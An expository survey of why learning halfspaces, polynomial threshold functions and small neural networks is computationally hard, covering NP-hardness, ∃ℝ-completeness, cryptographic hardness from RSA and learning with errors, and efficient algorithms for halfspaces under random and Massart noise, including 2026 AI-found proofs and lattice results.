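Practitioners often give a linear method extra features made by multiplying the original ones, for example with the polynomial kernel of a support vector machine. The resulting rule, called a polynomial threshold function, labels a point by the sign of a polynomial. If some degree-d polynomial fits all the data, linear programming finds one by solving for its coefficients, one for each product of up to d features. For 100 features and d = 3, there are 176,851 coefficients.

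Diakonikolas, O'Donnell and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find a degree-2 polynomial threshold function that fits a fraction 1/2 + ε of a set of noisily labelled examples, even if some halfspace fits a fraction 1 − ε. Assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, they also proved that, for any constant d, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a degree-d polynomial threshold function that fits 1/2 + ε of the examples, even if some degree-d function fits 1 − ε.

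Khot conjectured in 2002 that, for every positive ε and δ, if the alphabet is large enough, it is NP-hard to tell whether some assignment in a Unique Games instance satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the edges or none satisfies more than δ. The allowance ε is essential because an assignment that satisfies every edge is easy to find if one exists. The symbol at one point determines the symbols of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on, so it is enough to try each symbol at a starting point. This method fails when a few edges cannot be satisfied, much as Gaussian elimination fails when a few labels are wrong.

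The conjecture became a theorem on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released a proof written by an AI model, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. The abstract in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) describes a polynomial-time reduction from satisfiability to Unique Games for every fixed ε and δ. Such reductions encode each symbol as a long codeword and test that codeword. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and whose first reactions appear in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), said that this reduction uses a completely new code. According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), the code comes with noise that rarely changes the result for an honest encoding but shows up in linear alternatives of high rank. The disturbances in the halfspace test work similarly, rarely affecting a rule that relies on one symbol but almost always affecting one that relies on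 many.

The proof makes the 2010 degree-d theorem a plain NP-hardness result, but Arnab Bhattacharyya, Suprovat Ghoshal and Saket had already reached the same conclusion in 2018 without the conjecture. They showed that finding a degree-d threshold that does slightly better than guessing is NP-hard, even when a halfspace fits a 1 − ε fraction of the examples. Since every halfspace is also a degree-d threshold, their theorem includes the earlier one.

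| A rule of this kind fits 1 − ε | Output that must fit 1/2 + ε | Needed the conjecture? | NP-hard without it since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspace | Halfspace | No | 2006 |
| Conjunction | Halfspace | No | 2009 |
| Halfspace | Degree-2 threshold | No | 2010 |
| Degree-d threshold | Degree-d threshold | In the 2010 proof | 2018 |

Settling the conjecture has therefore changed little about what is known to be hard to learn. It also leaves the underlying assumption in place. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that none of the results released that day brings us any closer to resolving P versus NP.

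*On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) studies tables in which four symbols may share a partner, and proves hardness even when some assignment satisfies every edge. It follows that colouring a three-colourable network with k colours is NP-hard for every constant k. The translation from colouring to DNF formulas works for any number of terms, because two joined points can never share a term. So when the data are clean and some 3-term formula fits them perfectly, it is NP-hard to find even a 100-term formula that does.

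### Neural networks

Fitting a neural network to data can be NP-hard even without noise. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved this in 1988 for a network with three nodes. Two nodes compute halfspaces over the n inputs, and the third outputs the AND of their results. Deciding whether some choice of weights fits every example is NP-complete.

Their reduction starts from the set-splitting problem, which asks whether items can be divided into two teams so that none of the given three-item groups falls entirely within one team. The input with all 0s is a positive example. Each item gives a negative example with a 1 in that item's position and 0s elsewhere, and each group gives a positive example with 1s in the positions of its three items and 0s elsewhere.

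If a valid division exists, the first node gives weight −1 to the items of team A and +2 to those of team B, and outputs 1 when the total exceeds −1/2. The second node does the same with the teams swapped. A single item from team A gives the first node a total of −1, so the network rejects it. The network likewise rejects a single item from team B because of the second node. A group has at least one member on each team, so both totals are at least −1 − 1 + 2 = 0, and the network accepts it.

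Conversely, suppose some weights fit the examples. Each item must be rejected by at least one node, so we can put it on the team of a node that rejects it. That node accepts the all-zero input, so its threshold is below 0, and it rejects an item only if the item's weight is at or below the threshold. If all three items of a group were on the same team, their combined weight would also be below the threshold, and the node would wrongly reject the group.

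Modern networks mostly use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output a weighted sum of their inputs when it is positive and 0 otherwise. A single unit is easy to fit to clean data. Each example with a positive label gives a linear equation in the weights, and each example with label 0 gives the inequality that the sum is at most 0, so linear programming can find the weights. When the labels are noisy, we can no longer tell from an example's label whether its sum should be positive. For any fixed guess about which examples have positive sums, finding the best weights is a convex problem, but there may be exponentially many guesses. Pasin Manurangsi and Daniel Reichman proved in 2018 that minimising the squared error of one unit is NP-hard, even approximately. They also proved that minimising it for two units is NP-hard even if some weights fit all the data exactly.

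### Training as a problem about real numbers

In larger networks, the best weights may also be impossible to write down exactly. A problem is in NP only if its solutions have short descriptions. The class ∃ℝ, named for the existential theory of the reals, has no such requirement. *Beyond Bits* (2026) describes it as an analogue of NP in which the proposed solution consists of real numbers and is checked with exact real arithmetic. The standard problem in ∃ℝ is to decide whether a set of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution.

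Such solutions can be enormous. The 31 equations x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂², …, x₃₁ = x₃₀² fit on half a page, but x₃₁ has about a billion binary digits. Other solutions, such as those of x² = 2, have no finite binary expansion.

Mikkel Abrahamsen, Linda Kleist and Tillmann Miltzow proved in 2021 that deciding whether some weights bring a network's training error below a given threshold is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class ∃ℝ. Their proof used networks in which they could choose which nodes to connect. Daniel Bertschinger and colleagues later proved that it is also ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether a fully connected network with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLUs can fit the data exactly. They also showed that an exact fit to rational data may require irrational weights that are roots only of polynomials of very high degree.

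The difference comes from the second output. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so with one output the learner can assume that each outgoing weight is +1, −1 or 0. Once it has guessed which units are active on which examples, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and these have short solutions if they have any. With two outputs, rescaling can fix the size of only one of each unit's two outgoing weights. The other multiplies the incoming weights, which are also unknown, and chains of such products can encode arbitrary polynomial equations.

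If ∃ℝ is larger than NP, as most researchers expect, a fast solver for NP problems would not be enough to train these networks to an exact optimum. For a long time, the best general bounds were that ∃ℝ contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The upper bound came down in 2026. In February, Andrews, Garg and Schost showed in *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* (2026) that the corresponding problem for complex solutions is in the counting hierarchy, a class inside PSPACE. *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed the real case as open in June, and two AI-written proofs resolved it in the autumn.

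The lowest level of the counting hierarchy consists of questions about whether more than half of exponentially many candidates pass a quick test. At each higher level, the test can use answers from the level below. Machines that can answer such questions can compute a chosen digit of a huge number without writing the number down. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) gives a proof, written almost entirely by ChatGPT, that ∃ℝ lies within the fourth level. OpenAI's proof, released a week after that manuscript was complete, places ∃ℝ within the 26th level.

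The new bound implies that if a computer could answer majority questions in polynomial time, it could also decide in polynomial time whether a network can fit its data exactly. The bound does not make training faster, and the problem is still NP-hard. The difference between NP and ∃ℝ matters only for exact optima. With 64-bit weights, every candidate network has a short description, so deciding whether one of them reaches a given error is in NP.

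### What NP-hardness leaves open

NP-hardness rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. An algorithm for halfspaces that took n^(log n) steps would not contradict any of these theorems, so the theorems are compatible with a γ that tends to 0.

The theorems also depend on the form of the output. In the Gaussian construction for halfspaces, about 90% of the matching pairs of numbers differ by exactly 2^−50, and the sign of the difference always matches the label. A program that pairs up the nearly equal numbers in the two blocks and takes a majority vote over the signs of their differences is right almost every time, so it beats the best halfspace. Blum and Rivest's examples can also be labelled easily by a different kind of rule. If s is the number of 1s in the input, the polynomial (s − 1/2)(s − 3/2) is positive for s = 0 and s = 3 and negative for s = 1, so its sign labels every example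 correctly, whether or not a valid division into teams exists.

Servedio calls this kind of hardness representation-dependent, as opposed to hardness that holds for every form of output. There is some evidence that agnostically learning conjunctions is hard for every form of output, because an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient learner for DNF formulas, and nobody has found one. This evidence does not establish NP-hardness, which researchers have good reason to think is difficult to prove for improper learners (see the section on learning general circuits).

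The reduction behind the theorem about conjunctions and halfspaces produces examples too large for anyone to write down. For ε = 0.1, it requires constraints on about k = 1,000 points. The size of the alphabet is then 7^((J+1)k) with J = 4^(17k), so the number of coordinates in a single block has more than 10^10,000 digits. The reduction still counts as polynomial because this number is constant for any fixed ε. Under milder conditions, the same problems can become tractable. For example, when the inputs and weights of a ReLU unit have length at most 1, Manurangsi and Reichman's algorithm comes within any fixed ε of the lowest error in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

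## Hardness for every form of output, from cryptography

Cryptographic proofs use only the learner's predictions, so, unlike the NP-hardness proofs, they also cover improper learners. They assume that breaking some cipher, or solving a problem on which ciphers rely, is hard on average.

### Why a secure cipher produces unpredictable data

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An attacker can therefore make labelled examples by encrypting random bits and using each ciphertext as an input and its bit as the label. Decryption with the secret key is a rule that labels all of these examples correctly. If an efficient learner could turn them into a program, of any form, that predicted the bits in new ciphertexts noticeably better than guessing, the attacker could run that program on intercepted messages,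 so the cipher would not be secure.

The attacker has enough data. A 2,048-bit secret key allows at most 2^2048 decryption rules, so by the sample-size formula for clean labels, about 14,000 examples suffice for 90% accuracy.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant introduced this argument in 1989. To prove that a class is hard to learn, they needed a cipher whose decryption rules belong to that class. The RSA cipher encrypts a number x by raising it to a public power and keeping the remainder on division by a public number N. With N = 33 and the power 3, the number 5 becomes 125, whose remainder is 26. The learner's example is the encrypted number, 26, and its label is the last binary digit of x, here 1. Predicting this digit slightly better than chance is known to be as hard as recovering all of x.

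Decryption raises the ciphertext, 26, to a secret power, here 7. A simple rule cannot carry out such a long chain of multiplications, so Kearns and Valiant include the ciphertext's repeated squares in the input. Here the input lists 26, 26² = 16 and 26⁴ = 25, all modulo 33. Anyone can compute these numbers, so including them does not weaken the encryption. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, the rule only has to multiply all three, and 26 · 16 · 25 equals 5 modulo 33. In general, the rule multiplies the listed numbers that correspond to a 1 in the secret power's binary form, and a Boolean formula of polynomial size can do this. So if RSA is secure, no efficient learner can predict the output of such formulas. Kearns and Valiant proved the same for finite automata, simple machines that read their input one symbol at a time.

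### Learning with errors

A large enough quantum computer would break RSA, and RSA decryption is too complicated for a class as simple as halfspaces to represent. Most later results rest on learning with errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in a 2005 paper, reissued as *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* (2024). LWE extends noisy parity to a larger modulus q. The secret s is a list of n numbers between 0 and q − 1. Each input x is a random list of the same kind, and its label is s·x plus a small random error, modulo q.

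Suppose q = 97 and the secret is s = (12, 45). The inner product of the input (30, 7) with s is 675, which is 93 modulo 97, and an error of 2 makes the label 95. The input (81, 50) gives 21 modulo 97, and an error of −1 makes the label 20. Without errors, these two equations would determine s. Gaussian elimination multiplies equations by large numbers, which magnifies the errors until they spread over the whole range from 0 to 96.

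Regev also built a cipher from LWE. Its public key is a long list of such examples. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of them and, if the bit is 1, adds 48 (about q/2) to the label. The two examples above add up to the input (14, 57) with label 18, so an encrypted 1 is (14, 57) with label 66. The holder of the secret computes s·x = 17, subtracts it from 66 and gets 49, which is close to 48, so the bit is 1. A result close to 0 or 97 would mean the bit is 0.

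There is better evidence that LWE is hard than that noisy parity is. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for even the hardest instances of two problems about lattices, which are the sets of all whole-number combinations of given vectors. GapSVP asks whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is below a given length or exceeds it by some polynomial factor. SIVP asks for n linearly independent lattice vectors whose lengths are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible. Chris Peikert gave a non-quantum reduction from GapSVP in 2009. These reductions do not show that LWE is as hard as NP-hard problems, because with the approximation factors they allow, GapSVP is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP, which few theorists believe.

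Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used Regev's cipher in 2006 to prove that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn. Such a rule labels a point positive if it lies on the positive side of every one of several hyperplanes. They wrote the ciphertext as N bits. Each bit contributes some fixed amount between 0 and q − 1 to the decrypted value, so the total t is a weighted sum below Nq. The encrypted bit is 1 when t is far from every multiple of q. The condition for one multiple, jq, is

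(t − jq)² > (q/4)²

Expanding the square gives a weighted sum of the bits and of products of pairs of bits, so each condition is a halfspace over those features. Decryption is therefore an intersection of about N halfspaces over about N² features. Adding irrelevant features increases the total number of features, d, until the number of halfspaces is only d^c, for any constant c > 0. An efficient learner for such intersections would break the cipher, even if it required every label to be correct.

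### From equations to stripes

A single halfspace is easy to learn from clean data, so a hardness proof for it has to use noise. The recent proofs start from a continuous version of LWE, which Joan Bruna, Regev and others introduced in 2021. The inputs are standard Gaussian points in d dimensions, w is a secret direction of length 1, and the label is

z = γ·(w·x) + e (modulo 1)

where e is a small error and γ here is a frequency, unrelated to the exponent that measures speed-ups. As a point moves along w, its label rises from 0 to 1, drops back to 0 and starts again. Moving the point at right angles to w does not change the label. The task is to tell these labels from random ones that have nothing to do with the inputs.

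Bruna and colleagues gave a quantum reduction from lattice problems to this task. In 2022 Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan gave a non-quantum reduction from ordinary LWE. They first convert the problem to one whose secret has only k nonzero entries, each +1 or −1. They then divide the inputs and labels by q, so they lie between 0 and 1, and add a little noise to the inputs so they no longer lie on a grid. This noise introduces an error that grows with the length of the secret, which is one reason for making the secret short.

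The next step replaces each coordinate with a random number that has the same fractional part, chosen so that the result is Gaussian. For instance, 0.3 might become −0.7 or 1.3. Because the secret consists of whole numbers, this changes s·x by a whole number and leaves the label valid modulo 1. Rescaling then gives a standard Gaussian.

The reduction obtains a classification problem by replacing z with +1 if it lies in the first half of its range and −1 if it lies in the second half. The labels then form alternating positive and negative stripes perpendicular to w. If z was random, the new labels are also random, with +1 and −1 equally likely.

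### How a halfspace detects the stripes

The halfspace that predicts +1 when w·x is positive has its boundary at 0. On the positive side of the boundary, the labels alternate in stripes, starting with a positive one. The Gaussian density falls with distance from 0, so each positive stripe contains slightly more points than the negative stripe that follows it. For example, if the pattern repeats every T = 0.1, the positive stripe from 1 to 1.05 contains 1.18% of the points and the next stripe contains 1.12%. The same happens with the signs reversed on the other side of the boundary. Over all stripes, the halfspace is right about 51% of the time. In general, its accuracy is about 1/2 + T/10.

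An agnostic learner can therefore tell the stripes from coin flips, by the same argument as in the statistical-query bound for halfspaces. With ε = 0.005, it must return a rule with error of at most 49.5% on the striped data. A test on 100,000 fresh examples can distinguish this from the 50% error on coin flips, because its sampling error is only about 0.16 percentage points. The test works for a rule of any form, and telling the two cases apart solves the continuous LWE problem.

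When q is a prime of polynomial size, an attacker can recover the secret using any method that tells LWE data from random data. To test a guess g for the secret's first number, the attacker draws a random r for each example, adds r to the first number in the input and adds r·g to the label. The new examples are still valid LWE data if the guess is right, but their labels are completely random if it is wrong. The attacker needs at most q guesses for each of the n numbers. An efficient agnostic learner would therefore let the attacker recover the secret from which the reduction built the direction w.

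### The bounds for Gaussian inputs

*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) and *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) independently reach similar bounds. Tiegel uses the halfspace through the origin described above. Diakonikolas and colleagues use two halfspaces with parallel boundaries, pointing in opposite directions. Both halfspaces predict +1 in a thin band inside one positive stripe, and they disagree everywhere else. Exactly one is right wherever they disagree, and both are nearly always right in the band. Their error rates therefore sum to less than 1, by an amount proportional to T, so at least one of them beats guessing.

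Neither of those halfspaces passes through the origin. Huang and Juba extended the result to homogeneous halfspaces, which do, in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (April 2026). They write the stripe pattern as a sum of sine waves and show that the first wave alone gives the homogeneous halfspace enough of an advantage. Tiegel's proof already covered homogeneous halfspaces, but only for ε of about 1/√d. The table gives the running times that each result rules out.

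| Source | Class | Range of ε | Running time ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | Halfspaces | From about 1/√(d log d) to 1/(log d)^a, for any a > 1/2 | d^O((1/(ε√(log d)))^α), for any α < 2 |
| Huang and Juba | Homogeneous halfspaces | The same | The same |
| Tiegel | Halfspaces | About 1/√d | d^Ω(1/(ε^(2−β)·log(1/ε))), for any β > 0 |
| Tiegel | Sign of a degree-r polynomial | About r/√d | d^Ω(r^(2−β)/(ε^(2−β)·log(r/ε))), for any β > 0 |
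| Diakonikolas and colleagues | One ReLU, squared error | Up to 1/(log d)^a, for any a > 2 | d^Ω((1/(ε·log²d))^α), for any α < 1/2 |

The known algorithm for halfspaces takes time d^O(1/ε²), so the lower bounds nearly match it. Before these results, the best lower bound for unrestricted algorithms was d^Ω(log(1/ε)), which Klivans and Kothari derived from sparse noisy parity. With a million features and ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, the exponent is about 7 in the older bound, close to 720 in the LWE bound and 10,000 in the algorithm's running time.

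The factor √(log d) comes from the step that makes the inputs Gaussian. The Gaussian must have width about √(log d) for all d coordinates to have nearly uniform fractional parts. A secret with k nonzero entries then gives stripes with period about 1/√(k log d). Since ε must be comparable to that period, k is about 1/(ε² log d).

Enumeration tries roughly d^k sparse secrets, and the bounds rule out a running time of d^(k^β) for every β < 1. The bounds therefore do not rule out quadratic speed-ups over enumeration, or even methods whose speed-up exponent falls slowly to 0 as k grows. They do rule out any running time polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

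Huang and Juba's theorem means that no polynomial-time learner can achieve an error of OPT + 1/(log d)^a for any a > 1/2. Known algorithms achieve OPT + ε in polynomial time for any constant ε, but they take about d^(log d) steps when ε = 1/√(log d). Huang and Juba prove similar limits for finding a halfspace whose positive side contains as few negative examples as possible, and for auditing whether a classifier treats some group defined by a halfspace unfairly.

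In all the hard cases with Gaussian inputs, even the best halfspace barely beats guessing. Tiegel points out that the same is true of every earlier lower bound for this problem. Efficient algorithms can reach an error of C·OPT + ε for some constant C, but this guarantees nothing when OPT is 49%. The bounds therefore do not show that learning is hard on Gaussian data when some halfspace is right 99% of the time.

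### When almost all the labels are right

Tiegel proves a much stronger result when the data need not be Gaussian. If the lattice problems are hard, no polynomial-time learner can achieve an error below 1/2 − 1/d^c for any constant c, even when the best halfspace has error exp(−(log d)^(1−c′)) for some constant c′ between 0 and 1. The best halfspace's error therefore falls below any fixed percentage as d grows. The NP-hardness theorems of 2006 also covered data that some halfspace classifies almost perfectly, but they applied only to learners that output halfspaces.

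The proof starts from continuous LWE in n dimensions, with n only slightly larger than log d. It labels examples with z close to 0 as +1 and those with z close to 1/2 as −1, and discards the rest. The remaining data lie in thin, well-separated layers along w, with alternating labels. A polynomial in w·x that changes sign between neighbouring layers labels the central layers correctly and makes mistakes only far from the centre, where there are very few points.

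The reduction turns this polynomial into a halfspace by giving the learner every product of up to a certain number of coordinates as a separate feature. This raises the dimension from n to d, and a learner that runs in time polynomial in d would solve continuous LWE in subexponential time. This step doesn't work for Gaussian inputs, because products of Gaussian coordinates are not Gaussian.

Amit Daniely had obtained a bound of the same strength in 2016 from a different assumption, which concerns random systems of XOR equations that each fix the parity of K unknown bits. Known methods need about n^(K/2) equations to certify that no assignment satisfies nearly all of a random system, and Daniely assumed that no efficient algorithm can do this with far fewer. The reduction treats equations as inputs and their right-hand sides as labels. If some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations,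 a halfspace over suitable features fits nearly all the labels. If the right-hand sides are random, the learner cannot predict them on fresh equations. Daniely's bound holds even for binary inputs, but unlike Tiegel's, it is not supported by the hardness of a worst-case problem.

In Tiegel's construction, the best halfspace is always wrong on the outermost negative layers. Massart noise does not allow this, because each label must be right with probability at least 1 − η. In 2022 Diakonikolas, Kane, Pasin Manurangsi and Lisheng Ren avoided this problem by combining layers of continuous LWE data so that the labels follow a polynomial threshold function with Massart noise. They then turned the polynomial into a halfspace as before.

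They proved that if LWE takes subexponential time, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below some constant times η, even when OPT is as small as 2^(−(log d)^c) for any constant c between 0 and 1. This extends the earlier statistical-query bound to all efficient algorithms, so no efficient algorithm can beat the 2019 guarantee by more than a constant factor.

### Small neural networks

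An intersection of halfspaces is a neural network with one hidden layer, so Klivans and Sherstov's theorem also shows that small networks can be hard to learn from clean data. Learning might seem easier in practice, because inputs are not usually encrypted messages and the weights of trained networks might be less contrived than a secret key.

In 2020, Daniely and Gal Vardi tested the idea about weights on networks with one hidden layer and weights drawn from a natural distribution, such as the normal or the uniform. Under an assumption about random constraint problems, they proved that no efficient algorithm can learn most of these networks on every input distribution. So no generic property of random weights is enough to make learning easy. But an adversary can choose the inputs in this theorem based on the weights.

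In 2021 they also proved hardness for Gaussian inputs, assuming that local pseudorandom generators exist. These generators stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random, with each output bit depending on only a few input bits. Under the same assumption, ReLU networks are hard to learn on arbitrary inputs if the number of hidden units grows with the dimension, however slowly.

In 2022, Sitan Chen, Aravind Gollakota, Klivans and Raghu Meka proved that, under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn polynomial-size ReLU networks with two hidden layers, even when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels contain no noise. They assumed the hardness of learning with rounding, a relative of LWE in which each label is s·x rounded to a coarse grid. The rounding hides the secret s as random errors do in LWE, but the label is still an exact function of the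 input, which a network can compute.

The remaining difficulty is that rounding works on discrete inputs, while a ReLU network is continuous. Dividing the real line into intervals of equal Gaussian probability turns each coordinate into a discrete value, but the network cannot jump at the boundary between two intervals. A technique from Daniely and Vardi handles this by making the network output 0 whenever a coordinate is close to a boundary, so those examples contain no information about the secret.

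Even a single ReLU is hard to fit under adversarial labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that, on the striped data, the best ReLU has a slightly lower squared error than the constant prediction 0, while on coin-flip labels no predictor does better than that constant. The ReLU's advantage is of order T⁴, compared with T for a halfspace, which explains the weaker exponent in the table.

### How much hardness the bounds need

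The learning bounds need a stronger hardness assumption about LWE than most cryptography does. Diakonikolas and colleagues, as well as Huang and Juba, assume that solving LWE takes more than 2^(n^β) steps for every β < 1, with a modulus polynomial in n and errors of about √n.

They need this because the secrets can be short. When ε is just below 1/√(log d), the underlying LWE secret has only slightly more than log d numbers, and the same is true in Tiegel's construction for almost clean labels. An attack on ordinary LWE that took n^(log n) steps would solve these instances in far less than polynomial time in d, and the arguments for both bounds would fail. When ε is close to 1/√d, the secret has nearly d numbers, so the same attack would take about d^(log d) steps and would not by itself give a polynomial-time learner.

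Smaller improvements do not threaten the assumption. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Han, Gao and Hu, 2026) solves ordinary LWE in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n), which for large n is slower than 2^(n^β) for every β < 1. The algorithm also requires either errors smaller than any fixed power of n or a modulus larger than any polynomial. The learning bounds use errors of about √n and a polynomial modulus, so the algorithm does not apply to them.

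The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 has led to attacks on structured versions of LWE, in which the coefficients of n equations all come from a single list of n random numbers by shifting the list and changing signs. Four equations in four unknowns need only four random numbers instead of sixteen. This makes keys much shorter, and most lattice ciphers in everyday use rely on this structure.

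*Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents one such attack, written by ChatGPT with Smart's prompting. The attack encodes the equations as a network of constraints and applies the new satisfiability methods. The structure keeps the network small, with on the order of n·log W connections when the errors take W possible values. The running time is subexponential only if log W grows more slowly than √(log n), which excludes errors of about √n, where log W is proportional to log n. For ordinary LWE, writing out the equations directly takes on the order of n² connections, too many for the method to help, as with noisy parity.

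### The attack on structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an internal Claude model. One gives a quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, puts the algorithm's running time at n^(poly(k)·log n), where n is the size of each structured block and k, the rank, is the number of blocks. For a fixed rank this is n^O(log n), which is quasi-polynomial.

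The attack applies to module lattices over power-of-two cyclotomic rings. According to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, the main American standards for quantum-resistant encryption, such as ML-KEM, use these rings with n between 256 and 1,024. The attack becomes faster than earlier ones only when n is far larger. CIRG estimates that it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions in the standards.

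Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the other three papers support the security of lattice encryption. CIRG considers the findings meaningful evidence that unstructured systems are secure.

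The learning bounds rest on unstructured problems. Diakonikolas and colleagues, and Huang and Juba, state their assumptions for inputs drawn uniformly and independently, with no algebraic relation between the equations. Tiegel relies on GapSVP and SIVP for general lattices. Regev's cipher, which Klivans and Sherstov used, is also unstructured. An algorithm for general lattices would also solve the structured ones, but an algorithm for structured lattices need not solve the general ones, so Anthropic's attack does not affect these bounds.

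A quantum attack on unstructured LWE would weaken these hardness bounds without necessarily refuting them. The reduction from LWE to halfspaces is classical, so a fast classical learner would give a fast classical algorithm for LWE. The bounds for classical learners would therefore stand as long as LWE remained hard for classical computers, but they would lose the support of Regev's worst-case theorem, because its reduction is quantum.

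No such attack is publicly known. In 2026, Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, but *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry refuted the claim by August. They proved that the algorithm discards information it needs, so a better analysis could not make it work.

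In early December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) cites a joint statement in which Anthropic and OpenAI attribute the advisory to separate weaknesses their researchers had found. As of 5 December, there was no public record of a practical break of any encryption in use.

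## Halfspaces: where noise can be handled efficiently

Most of the hardness results so far concern halfspaces, but they require adversarial or Massart noise, and the strongest also require specially designed inputs. Efficient algorithms exist when the noise is milder or the inputs are better behaved.

### Random noise

Each labelled example is a linear inequality in the weights, and if all the labels are correct, linear programming finds a halfspace that fits them. A single wrong label can make the inequalities contradictory. The Perceptron, an algorithm from the 1950s, adapts to noise more easily. It starts with all weights at zero. Whenever it misclassifies an example, it adds the input to the weights if the label is +1 and subtracts it if the label is −1.

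The Perceptron can work from averages instead of single examples. If f is the true halfspace and h the current one, the average correction is half the average of (f(x) − h(x))·x. The learner can compute h(x) but not f(x), so it must estimate the average of f(x)·x from the noisy labels y. Under random classification noise at rate η, Kearns's correction for statistical queries does this by dividing the average of y·x by 1 − 2η.

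The Perceptron can also be slow when points lie very close to the boundary. If the inputs have length at most 1 and lie at least a distance ρ from the true boundary, it makes at most 1/ρ² corrections, which is 10,000 for ρ = 0.01. With b-bit coordinates, ρ can be smaller than 2^−b, and the number of corrections can then be exponential in b.

Avrim Blum, Alan Frieze, Ravi Kannan and Santosh Vempala removed this dependence in 1996, in *A polynomial-time algorithm for learning noisy linear threshold functions*. Their algorithm discards a small fraction of outliers and rescales the remaining points so that they spread equally in every direction. A reasonable share of the points must then lie at a reasonable distance from any boundary, and the Perceptron classifies those reliably. The algorithm sets those points aside and repeats on the rest, so its output is a list of halfspaces to apply in order.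 In 1997 Edith Cohen gave a polynomial-time algorithm that outputs a single halfspace. Both algorithms work for every input distribution and every η below 1/2.

### Massart noise

Dividing by 1 − 2η does not work if the flipping probability varies from input to input. According to *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, until 2019 nobody knew of an efficient algorithm that reached even 49% error when η was 1%.

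The algorithm that Diakonikolas and colleagues found that year minimises an unusual convex loss. Let r be |w·x|, the distance of an input from the boundary of a candidate halfspace with weights w of length 1, and let λ be slightly larger than η. A misclassified example costs (1 − λ)r and a correctly classified one costs −λr. If the candidate is wrong at some input with probability e, the average cost there is

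e(1 − λ)r − (1 − e)λr = (e − λ)r

For the true halfspace, e is at most η at every input, so its average loss is negative. Convex optimisation can therefore find weights with negative average loss. The resulting rule may be poor overall, but its error rate must be below λ on inputs beyond some distance from its boundary. If the error rate were at least λ beyond every distance, the average loss could not be negative.

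Suppose λ is 0.2, and a candidate is wrong on 5% of the half of the inputs at distance 1 and on 60% of the half at distance 0.1. Its overall error is 32.5%, but its average cost is

½ · (0.05 − 0.2) · 1 + ½ · (0.6 − 0.2) · 0.1 = −0.055

The learner uses this candidate only for the far half, where it is wrong 5% of the time, and looks for a new one on the near half. Outlier removal keeps the number of rounds polynomial. The error is below λ in every round, which gives the guarantee of η + ε.

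This guarantee can be far above OPT. If noise flips 40% of the labels on 1% of the inputs and none elsewhere, OPT is 0.4% but the guarantee is about 40%. A rule that is wrong on 39% of a noiseless region passes the test in each round, because the learner cannot distinguish errors caused by noise from errors caused by a bad rule. The statistical-query and lattice bounds from earlier sections show that no efficient method is likely to do better than a constant times η for every input distribution.

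The gap disappears when the inputs are well-behaved. *Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise Under Structured Distributions* (2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches error OPT + ε when the inputs follow a log-concave distribution and the boundary passes through the centre. Log-concave distributions include Gaussians and uniform distributions on convex bodies. Earlier algorithms, starting in 2015, handled inputs spread uniformly over a sphere.

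### Adversarial labels and polynomial regression

Efficient agnostic learning of halfspaces also requires an assumption about the input distribution. The main method is polynomial regression, which Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio introduced in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (2005). *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) still called it essentially the only known technique for the problem in high dimensions.

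The learner fits a polynomial p of degree k to the labels y, which are +1 or −1, by minimising the average of |p(x) − y|. This is a linear program whose unknowns are the coefficients of p. The learner then picks the threshold t between −1 and 1 that gives the fewest training errors, and predicts +1 whenever p(x) exceeds t.

We can see why this works by drawing t uniformly at random from [−1, 1] instead. If p(x) = 0.4 and the label is +1, the prediction is wrong when t is above 0.4, which has probability 0.3. In general, the probability of an error is at most |p(x) − y|/2. The best threshold does at least as well as a random one does on average, so its error is at most half the average of |p(x) − y|.

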